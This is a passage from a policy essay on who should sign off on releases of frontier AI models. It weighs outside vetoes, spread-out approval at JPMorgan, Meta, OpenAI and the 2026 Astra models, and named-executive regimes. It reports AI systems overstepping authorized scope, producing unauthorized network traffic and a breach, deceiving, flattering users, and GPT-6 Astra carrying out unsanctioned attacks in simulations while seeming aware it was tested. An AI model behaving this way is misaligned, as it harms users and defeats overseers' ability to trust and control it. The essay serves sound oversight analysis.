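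The government showed that it could stop a model within hours. But it acted after the release, and Anthropic said the directive didn't specify the national security concerns. A senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A company needs to know the criteria for a test beforehand so that it can prepare.

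Anthropic objected to the process, but told AP that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair process set by law. Amodei has proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

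### Ignorance, capture and delay

Outsiders will usually know less about a model than the people who built it. Access similar to an employee's narrows the gap, and insiders don't always understand what they see either. OpenAI's engineers saw early signs of the 2026 agent incident about two months before they understood what those signs meant. The company could also be required to prove its case, so that the outsider would only have to judge whether the argument was convincing. But someone with little understanding may approve anything that looks right, as some authorizing officials do, or stop anything unfamiliar.

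An outsider who depends on the company for money may also go easy on it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit each contributor to 20% of the independent body's funding, so the body would need at least five contributors. They would also require supervisors to wait before taking a job at the company. These rules would help, but few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for an AI company or will want to.

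Giving government the power to veto on safety grounds solves the funding problem but exposes the decision to politics. Officials could use the veto to punish a company they dislike, or refuse to use it because they want the country to stay ahead of China. A law with published criteria, time limits and a quick appeal would make abuse harder, but it would do less about a government that chooses not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record decisions not to intervene so that others can review them. Bank regulators loosened their guidance in April 2026, which shows that outside oversight can weaken without any company asking its own board to lower its standards.

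Of the objections to outside sign-off, delay has the most obvious cost. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. The reply in Fortune (2026) is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the risk. Holding the agent back for two months would cost its maker about $6 million in revenue and deprive its users of 60 million sessions. Counting only the lost revenue, the delay would be worthwhile on average if it cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points, but it would be hard to justify if it only prevented misdirected emails.

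The list of actions that a supervisor can stop is therefore very important. The suggested list includes letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. Read literally, that would cover the email agent and almost every other commercial agent, so the supervisor would soon have as many files to review as an overworked authorizing official. A severity threshold would keep the supervisor's attention on the dangerous cases.

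An outside check could also make the company's own signatory less careful. An executive who expects the supervisor to catch any serious mistake may read the evidence quickly, then treat the supervisor's silence as approval. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the company remains responsible for the safety of its models. That principle is right, but it doesn't stop an individual from becoming less careful. Requiring the executive to sign, with written reasons, before hearing the supervisor's view would help more.

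### Why a veto still needs a signature

An outside veto doesn't replace sign-off inside the company, because choosing not to block a release is different from deciding to release. Someone inside the company still has to choose the safeguards, compare the remaining risk with the tolerance, and commit the money and staff to deal with problems after launch. An outside supervisor can't assign engineers to the agent's filter, and also needs a named person to question and a decision to object to.

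An outside decision-maker's share of responsibility depends on what happens if it does nothing. Under the plan in *Who Can Say No?*, a release goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, so only the company has accepted the risk. Under a system like aircraft certification, the model can't be released until an agency approves it. The agency then shares responsibility for the decision, and the company's signature could become a formality. To prevent that, the law could require a named executive to certify the evidence and answer for anything the company left out.

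Federal security rules already allow an outside official to sign jointly with an inside one, and either can withdraw. For a frontier model, separate entries would be clearer. The company's executive would accept the risk, and the outside supervisor would record whether they objected and why. After an accident, investigators could see whether the executive had ignored a warning or the supervisor had failed to give one.

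An outside supervisor with sensibly limited powers would probably have no decision to record on the agent's 200 unauthorized actions a day. The harm is real but too small and too easy to reverse to justify an outside veto, so the only protection at release would be the person inside the company who signs off.

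## How known hazards get released when approval is spread out

Releasing an AI product usually takes several people's approval, but a hazard can still be released even when some of them know about it. Companies divide approval because it requires different kinds of expertise. A lawyer can't judge whether an AI agent's filter catches 90% of unauthorized actions, and the engineer who can may not know what the company would owe a client whose details went to a stranger. But when each person approves something different, there may be a hazard that nobody's approval covers.

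### Five ways approval fails

Each reviewer may clear only one part of the product. Suppose the privacy team lets the agent read client lists because the lists stay inside the company, while the security team lets it send email because none of the test messages contained anything sensitive. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they allow the agent to email a client list to a stranger. Adding another reviewer who also checks only one part wouldn't help, because the hazard comes from the combination of permissions.

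Silence may count as consent. A product manager sends the release plan to ten people, asks for objections by Friday and hears nothing. The file then lists ten approvals, although some of the ten may never have opened the plan. Ten readers can still be better than one. If a person reading alone would object to a real hazard half the time, ten people acting independently are more likely to raise at least one objection, unless each relies so heavily on the other nine that their own chance of objecting falls below about 6.7%.

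Advisers may be able to warn against a release but not stop it. Somebody has to weigh their warning against other considerations, so an executive who rejects it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The problem arises when nobody feels responsible for the rejection. The advisers think they did their job by warning, and the executive thinks a product that has been through a safety review must be safe enough.

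A temporary exception may never end. If the company allows 200 unauthorized actions a day for sixty days, the agent will keep running after day sixty unless someone stops it.

Finally, a warning may not reach anyone with the authority to act on it. An engineer who notices misdirected emails is supposed to tell a team leader, who tells a department head, who tells the executive in charge. If each of the three passes the warning on 80% of the time, the executive hears it only about half the time. The warning may also become milder at each step, or the engineer may not recognize the misdirected emails as a warning sign.

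The general problem is that each person does less because others share the duty, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. To show that diffusion caused a bad release, an investigator needs evidence that somebody knew about the hazard beforehand and that the division of work kept that knowledge from affecting the decision. A list of approvers is not enough. If the person in charge heard a clear warning and went ahead anyway, the decision was bad, but diffusion didn't cause it, because the approval process had delivered the warning.

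### JPMorgan's risk model, 2012

The best-documented case is JPMorgan's 2012 loss of at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. A JPMorgan management task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* two months later.

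The bank limited the office's trading partly by its value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million, due to expire on 31 January.

At the end of that month, the office switched to a new model that some of its staff had wanted because they thought the old one overstated the risk. Although the portfolio had not become any safer, the new model halved the office's value at risk, from $132 million to $66 million, so the bank no longer needed the higher limit.

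The bank's model reviewers had approved the change knowing that staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied and pasted the data by hand, which the reviewers noted was prone to error. They attached a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but the task force found that they had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time. Neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk staff checked whether the office had done it.

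One formula in the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeler had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half the intended size, which made the market look calmer and the portfolio safer. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The lack of follow-up shows most clearly how responsibility was spread out. The people who knew about the weakness documented it fairly well and proposed a fix, but nobody was responsible for switching the model off if the fix wasn't made. US regulators had recommended deadlines and limits on use for exceptions to validation in guidance issued only nine months earlier, in 2011.

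People also let the risk through by not objecting. By the Senate subcommittee's count, the office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The subcommittee also criticized the OCC, the bank's regulator, for not questioning a new model that lowered the reported risk so sharply. The OCC's silence wasn't formal approval, but it meant one fewer chance for someone to examine the model.

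However, divided approval explains only part of what happened. The reviewers knew the process was prone to error, but didn't know about this error. The task force found some evidence that they hurried because the office was pressing them, an incentive problem that a single reviewer would have faced too. The model also made a dangerous portfolio look ordinary but didn't place any trades, and nobody can say how much smaller the loss would have been with the right number.

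The case suggests that one senior signature is not enough. Dimon, the chief executive, personally approved the higher limit in writing, with an expiry date, and the portfolio kept growing. The board later halved his pay for 2012, and in 2013 regulators fined the bank $920 million.

### Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. The rules, more than 200 pages long, defined what behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the Reuters article carried by Global News.

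Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages that month, after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office noted that Meta had called including the passage an error, and objected that the company had used the rules internally and revised them only after the press got involved.

Whoever wrote the sentence must have known about the hazard, but what the approvers knew is much less clear. They may have missed it, since a lawyer reading 200 pages for legal liability and an engineer reading them for feasibility could both skip a passage that each expected the policy staff to check. The approvers may also have noticed it and assumed that another department had thought it through, or they may have discussed it and agreed to it.

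Diffusion would explain the passage in the first two situations but not in the last, in which several departments made a bad decision together. Meta's description of the passage as an error doesn't show which situation occurred, since people use the word for both oversights and judgments they regret. The public account identifies three departments and one job title, but it doesn't include a reason for the passage, any objection to it, or the name of a person who accepted it.

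The case shows that approval by three departments did not guarantee that anyone had considered the worst passages in the rules. Meta removed them within weeks of a reporter's question, so someone at the company had the authority to change the rules all along. Apparently, nobody with that authority had a reason to review the passages until the reporter asked.

A mistake in rules like these also spreads further than a mistake in one release. If a product team wrongly approves the agent's email tool, the mistake affects that agent's users. Contractors who follow a wrong rule can build it into every model they help train, and each can reasonably say that the legal department approved it.

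### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI gives a fuller account of its own mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how it came to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

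OpenAI's update combined several changes, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff assessed it separately. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the failure in which each reviewer approves one part, but staff also tested the finished model, and those tests did not reveal the problem.

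Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. Its research on related problems, such as users becoming emotionally reliant on the model, was not yet part of the launch process.

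OpenAI says it then had to decide whether testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and now calls that the wrong decision. The rollout was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

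OpenAI refers to the people who decided only as "we". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode collects public remarks by two named employees. A model designer mentioned a flawed system message, and the head of model behavior said the company had not built in enough nuance when it used feedback from users. Both remarks concern the cause of the sycophancy, not who approved the launch.

Whoever made the decision knew about the testers' warning, but the testers could not stop the launch. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to hold back a model. A general feeling that something was off had even less influence on launch decisions.

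OpenAI's use of its researchers is better evidence of diffusion. One part of the company was studying the kind of harm the update caused, while another part approved the update without testing for that harm. But it isn't known whether the researchers would have spotted the problem in this version or objected to the launch.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behavior before launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests look good. This gives the testers' doubts more weight. But the company did not say who would give the approval, so after another bad launch it could still attribute the decision to "we" without naming who made it.

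### The two-month delay at OpenAI in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in 2026 followed signs of trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, write that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

If the filter on the AI agent stopped working and nobody realized it for sixty days, the agent would take about 120,000 unauthorized actions instead of the 12,000 the company had expected.

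Several groups at OpenAI each held part of the responsibility. The engineers had the information, and whoever ran the tests had left the company's monitoring off. Senior managers could stop training, and did so once they understood the problem. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August.

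No public account identifies who was responsible for working out what the traffic in May meant, and it is unclear whether the engineers told anyone senior. If they told a middle manager who did not pass it on, the warning never reached anyone with the authority to act. If they thought the traffic was a minor fault, the company did not know about the risk, and a senior official with sole authority over it would not have known either.

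Diffusion of responsibility is therefore plausible here but not shown. This case also differs from the others because nobody was approving a release, so no one had to collect the evidence and read it.

One remedy would be to require engineers to report certain events to a named person within a day, whether or not the events look important. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record the time between a significant signal and an adequate assessment of it. They do not treat a delay of two months as typical, since the figure comes from one incident. OpenAI's early guidelines for training safety now include investigating incidents, but that helps only after someone has recognized an incident.

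### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

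The evidence was more specific than the GPT-4o testers' doubts. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported the actions it had taken during a task.

It isn't publicly known who made the decision. Jain, the safety chief, explained it, but someone else may have made it. OpenAI's framework gives the final say to the chief executive or a designee, who may have accepted a recommendation from the safety advisers. The product's managers may also have withdrawn the model before anyone had to overrule them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI, but "unilateral" there describes the company, not any person in it.

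The decision had real downsides for the company. Jackson notes that it came a day before DevDay, the company's event for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety, so a publicity stunt would have been risky, though Jackson expects some people to suspect one.

In April 2025, a poor result on deception mostly went into a record of progress. Seventeen months later, one helped keep a model off the market. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over deception may explain this change since GPT-4o. But the company also had measured scores to go on by then, the public was paying closer attention after the Hugging Face breach, and deception by a much more capable model is more dangerous. This one case therefore can't show whether the power to stop a release matters more than the number of people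 who approve it.

The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI's approval process reliably holds back risky models, because the company had released another model with worrying behavior less than a month earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released this predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity. On the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson, who describes the report, adds that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation.

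### Would one signature have made a difference?

| Case | What insiders knew beforehand | Who approved | Did diffusion contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | The model ran on a manual process prone to error | Model reviewers | Shown for the missing follow-up; its share of the loss is unknown |
| Meta, 2025 | Whoever wrote the passage knew; unclear for the approvers | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | Plausible |
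| GPT-4o, 2025 | Testers felt that something was off | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Plausible for the unused research; the testers' warning did get through |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Engineers had seen unauthorized traffic | No known approval | Plausible |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Two evaluations had become worse | Nobody; OpenAI withheld it, and the decision-maker is unknown | No sign of it |

The first four cases are well known because something went wrong, which makes them poor evidence of how often divided approval fails. Suppose large companies make 100 releases, 90 with divided approval and 10 with a single signatory, and 10% of each group go badly. Nine of the ten bad releases would then have had several approvers, even though dividing approval made no difference. Nearly every large company divides approval to some extent, so nearly every large failure will have had several approvers.

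A fair comparison would also need to include uneventful releases, with a record of who approved each one and which warnings they had. GPT-6.1 Astra is only one case of restraint, and it isn't evidence for or against a single signatory unless the decision-maker is known.

Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. A tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to cancel an update that users like. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't published how often testers had similar doubts about the others. If they had doubts about all five and only one went badly, four of the five warnings were false alarms. A company might still act on such warnings, since delaying an update for a week does little harm, but shipping would not have looked reckless at the time.

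The JPMorgan warning is less open to this objection because the reviewers wrote it down before the losses. The accounts of GPT-4o and the 2026 agents describe the early signs after people knew the outcome. A company that writes its own account may also understate a warning to seem less negligent. This is a practical reason to record objections at the time of approval, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

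Even if spreading out approval contributed to the release of the GPT-4o update, an executive deciding alone could easily have launched it too. That executive would have had good test results, satisfied users and a few uneasy testers. If one named person had signed off, others could have asked that person why. Experiments are better than case histories for testing whether people decide more carefully when they expect to be asked.

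A single signatory for Meta's rules would have faced the same 200 pages and might have signed after reading a summary, but could not have assumed that another department had checked the passage about children. At OpenAI in May 2026, the engineers needed someone to report to. Naming a signatory for releases would have changed nothing there, because there was no decision to sign.

At JPMorgan, one person with a duty to check on the automation would probably have caught the problem, because it took little judgment to tell whether the office had automated the spreadsheets. The bank could also have fixed this without changing who signed, by making the approval expire when the automation was due. The office would then have had to go back to the old model, or ask the reviewers for more time and explain why it was still copying and pasting.

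## Whether naming one person improves the decision

Naming one person to answer for a release probably makes that person think harder about it, if they have real power over the release and answer to someone who wants an accurate judgment. The evidence is indirect. Experiments have measured forecasts and investment choices, while studies of companies have mostly measured opinions, share prices and dismissals. None of the research below compares releases approved by one named person with releases approved by a group.

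### The case for sharing responsibility

Since no single person understands every part of the AI agent, an executive who signs off on all of it is mostly relying on other people's judgment.

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many people contribute to what a large organization does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) adds that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults. Suppose the agent deletes a hospital's archive because a tester ran short sessions, an engineer set the filter a little loosely and a manager skipped a meeting. Blaming each of them in proportion to their fault leaves most of the harm unaccounted for, and blaming one of them for all of it is unfair. Thompson thinks unfair blame also deters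 people less, because they can't avoid it by behaving well.

Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, apply a similar argument to companies. They work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells help with AI governance. Their example is a chatbot that customer service deploys, data scientists train, engineers monitor and compliance staff govern. They write that when it fails, the cause is usually a handoff that everyone assumed somebody else owned. They would make the business unit responsible for whether the use is appropriate, the technology team for monitoring, the lawyers or compliance staff for regulation and fairness, and the risk team for tracking incidents. They cite their experience and comments from a webinar, but no data on failures.

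Naming one person can also misplace blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. These operators have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped start the accident. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming mainly human error. The operators had made mistakes, but other people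 had designed the control room and decided to keep the reactor running.

A company could do the same thing deliberately by appointing a middle manager as the agent's risk owner, refusing every request for a delay, and dismissing the manager after the first deleted archive. Karimova and LeMay (2026) argue in *When no one is responsible* that people often attribute an organization's failures to individual leaders when the problem is structural. Dismissing the manager would not change the filter, the budget or the launch schedule.

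The opposite danger is that a signatory who is blamed only for failures will be too cautious, like some federal authorizing officials.

### One decider, many contributors

The usual reply is that several people can do the work while one person decides. The executive who decides doesn't have to understand the filter as well as its designers do, but must know enough to ask why the test sessions were so short.

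Minard and Mellendorf accept part of this. They want companies to decide in advance who can stop a launch and under what conditions. They also quote a complaint from the webinar: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." But their plan doesn't settle who decides when the owners disagree. If the technology team wants to wait two months for the fix and the business unit wants to launch on Monday, each is acting within its own area, and somebody still has to choose between them.

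Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must watch for flaws in how the organization works and correct them or recommend changes. This involves more people, as he says, but gives them more precise responsibilities. An executive may not foresee that the agent will email a particular client list to a stranger, but can reasonably be expected to know that such mistakes are likely when staff rush to launch.

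He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. If it excuses one approver, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) likewise argues that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when people act jointly. Companies may even have a motive to make it seem to disappear. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites research by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that firms may deliberately introduce the many-hands problem into AI supply chains.

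Thompson holds that people are less responsible for what they did in ignorance or under compulsion, unless the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. This suggests that a company has to give its signatory information and the authority to delay the agent, cap its use or switch it off. The information should include the test results and any written dissent, not just a summary from the product team.

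A signatory also needs a budget for review. If each session takes two minutes to read, reading the 50,000 sessions needed to find about ten missed actions would take one employee almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. An executive who can't pay for that review can't find out whether the risk they accepted has grown.

Finally, the executive responsible for signing needs protection for refusing. Waiting two months would cost the company about $6 million, and an executive who expects to lose a bonus over the delay may sign against their own judgment. The company could pay the same bonus whether or not the executive signs. It could also require anyone who overrules a refusal to sign the acceptance personally, with the refusal attached. Otherwise a chief executive could give the decision to someone more willing to sign.

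Whoever signs off needs to understand the agent and be independent, and these requirements can conflict. Thompson notes that overseers learn a lot from friends inside the organization, but those friendships can make them less independent. An executive from the product unit would understand the agent best and have the most to gain from launching it.

### What experiments found

Psychology experiments suggest that expecting to justify a judgment can make people think harder, but it can also make them defensive. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reviews experiments in which accountable people estimated probabilities better and took contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which they stuck with failing decisions or avoided risk indiscriminately. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted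 forms" of accountability made people more self-critical.

Process accountability would require the executive to explain how they weighed the evidence on the agent, whereas outcome accountability would depend only on what the agent went on to do.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, on their methods and explanations, or on both. The questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

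The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28 (lower is better), against 0.33 for the process group and 0.30 for the group judged on both. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between 0.28 and 0.33 is roughly the difference between assigning a probability of 63% and 59% to the outcome that occurred. The process group was better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts. A separate group with no accountability did worst, at 0.41, but the researchers warn that its members were not randomly assigned or well matched with the others.

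The forecasters learned about three times a month how questions had turned out. By contrast, an executive who accepts a 1% chance of disaster in each of ten releases has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and could mistake luck for good judgment. Outcome accountability therefore suits the agent's daily errors better than rare catastrophes.

The wider evidence is mixed. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability (a standardized difference of 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero). Outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did so on simple ones, by 0.96. But only three experiments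 used simple tasks, and results varied widely within each group of tasks. Because 39% of the participants came from the forecasting tournament, this is only partly independent confirmation.

Someone approving a release, unlike a forecaster, may also profit from a bad decision. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain their choice's likely outcome took more risks that could benefit themselves at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain their decision process. An executive with a launch bonus is in a similar position, which is a reason to examine how they reached the decision even if the release goes well.

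It also matters whom the executive answers to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led the staff to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An executive who answers only to a chief executive eager to launch may likewise emphasize the test results that favor launching.

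The evidence for telling people that they are responsible is more direct. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI-assisted hiring, cites an earlier experiment in which people who were made responsible for overall performance decided significantly better than people who were unaware of their responsibility. This finding doesn't establish that one responsible executive decides better than five.

### Britain's named bankers

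The UK's Senior Managers Regime is the largest attempt to make named executives answer for decisions in their area. A parliamentary commission recommended it after finding that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Since 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong, regulators ask whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it, so the regime mainly holds managers accountable for process.

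The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that responded believed the regime had improved behavior in the industry. However, a regulator was asking firms it supervises whether its own policy worked, and the PRA itself advises caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than 10% of regulated firms, but this is a minor problem because about 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 fairly well.

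The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The trend is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group and covered a wider range of staff over time.

More objective measures provide weaker evidence of an effect. Firms cut executives' variable pay after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to the effect of earlier pay rules. In about four and a half years, firms reported only 16 disciplinary cases against senior managers for breaking conduct rules. There were around 7,850 senior management roles, so this is about one case a year for every 2,200 roles. Managers may have behaved very well, or firms may have avoided reporting them.

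Firms told the PRA that they had better handovers between senior staff and clearer board responsibilities, which could plausibly lead to better decisions. Most also saw individual accountability as complementing the board's. However, some respondents to a survey in *SMCR*, by the banks' trade association UK Finance, thought the regime had encouraged people to concentrate on recording decisions rather than on the firm's culture.

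The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* says that ministers and regulators want to halve the burden of the decade-old regime while keeping individual accountability robust. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) states that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer. It may have done so, but its good reputation among bankers and regulators doesn't measure the risks that banks turned down.

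### Executives who certify the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A company might want a similar signature on the agent's record, though with a much lighter penalty.

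Shortly before the Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the top executives of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August 2002. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* used the deadline as a natural experiment. Share prices did not react noticeably when a company's executives certified, or just after the deadline if they had failed to. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures. But they may already have known which companies to trust, and executives could have checked the accounts more carefully without affecting the share price.

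The effect of the signature is also difficult to separate from the effects of the rest of the Act. *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, by Crews and Wilson, reviews nearly two decades of research on whether the law improved reported earnings. But the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and, in Section 404, required companies to assess their financial controls. If accounts became more reliable, any of these changes could have been responsible.

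Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied who gets blamed when companies have to correct their published accounts. They compared such companies just above and just below the threshold for exemption from Section 404. The exempt companies were more likely to replace their chief executives, but no more likely to replace their chief financial officers, who were more directly connected to the errors. Pozner and colleagues interpret the dismissals as largely symbolic. An AI company could likewise replace a well-known executive after an accident and keep the people who decided to skip the tests.

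### Security chiefs and personal liability

Two American cases made corporate security chiefs worry that they would be held personally responsible for their companies' failures. In the first, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016. Joe Sullivan, the security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and keep the breach quiet while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

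In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, after Russian hackers used the company's product to break into US government agencies. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

Prosecutors accused Sullivan of a cover-up, and the SEC's case against Brown concerned what the company told investors. Neither case was about accepting a residual risk, so a security chief who honestly recorded 200 unauthorized actions a day, and explained why the company could tolerate them, would be in a different position from either man.

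Security chiefs may take a less precise lesson from the cases. They have a reason to disclose breaches sooner, which is good, and to ask for insurance and legal protection, which is sensible. But they also have a reason to put fewer doubts in writing, in case a lawyer later quotes them. That would make decisions worse, because the next person to review the risk would not see the doubts. Interviews with nervous security chiefs can show how they feel, but not whether they now turn down risks they would once have accepted. Researchers would need to see decisions that companies normally keep secret to find that out.

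A company that wants honest records should make clear that it will support a signatory who discloses the evidence and gives reasons, even if the decision goes badly. It can still punish concealment. This would give signatories some protection from becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, without excusing an executive who ignored a warning.

### A parallel from AI agents, and a possible test

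*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers a suggestive parallel from an experiment with AI agents. A single agent, and then teams of nine, built programs to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The teams' programs generally missed more cases than the single agent's. Making one agent on a team the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring agents to refer concerns to a manager.

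The results fit the idea that the named person needs authority. But the safety lead alone worked better with some models than with others, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude. The agents also couldn't lose bonuses or go to prison, so their behavior is not a basis for predicting how executives would behave.

A company could test whether naming one person improves the decision by giving its managers realistic practice releases, some with a serious hazard in the file and some safe. It would randomly assign half the releases to committees and half to individual named managers who would have to explain their decisions afterwards. Both groups would get the same evidence and the same hours of expert help. The safe releases are necessary because a manager who rejected everything would catch every hazard. If committees caught half of the hazards and named managers caught 65%, about 170 hazardous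 files in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

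## Whether the older rules fit frontier models

When an authorizing official signs for a payroll system, the signature means something because the official knows what the system is for, can judge how it might fail and can switch it off. A frontier model makes most of this harder, and US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 model guidance partly because it changes so fast. In security and banking, a signature depends on five conditions:

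- The system has a boundary and a known use.
- Someone can estimate the remaining risk.
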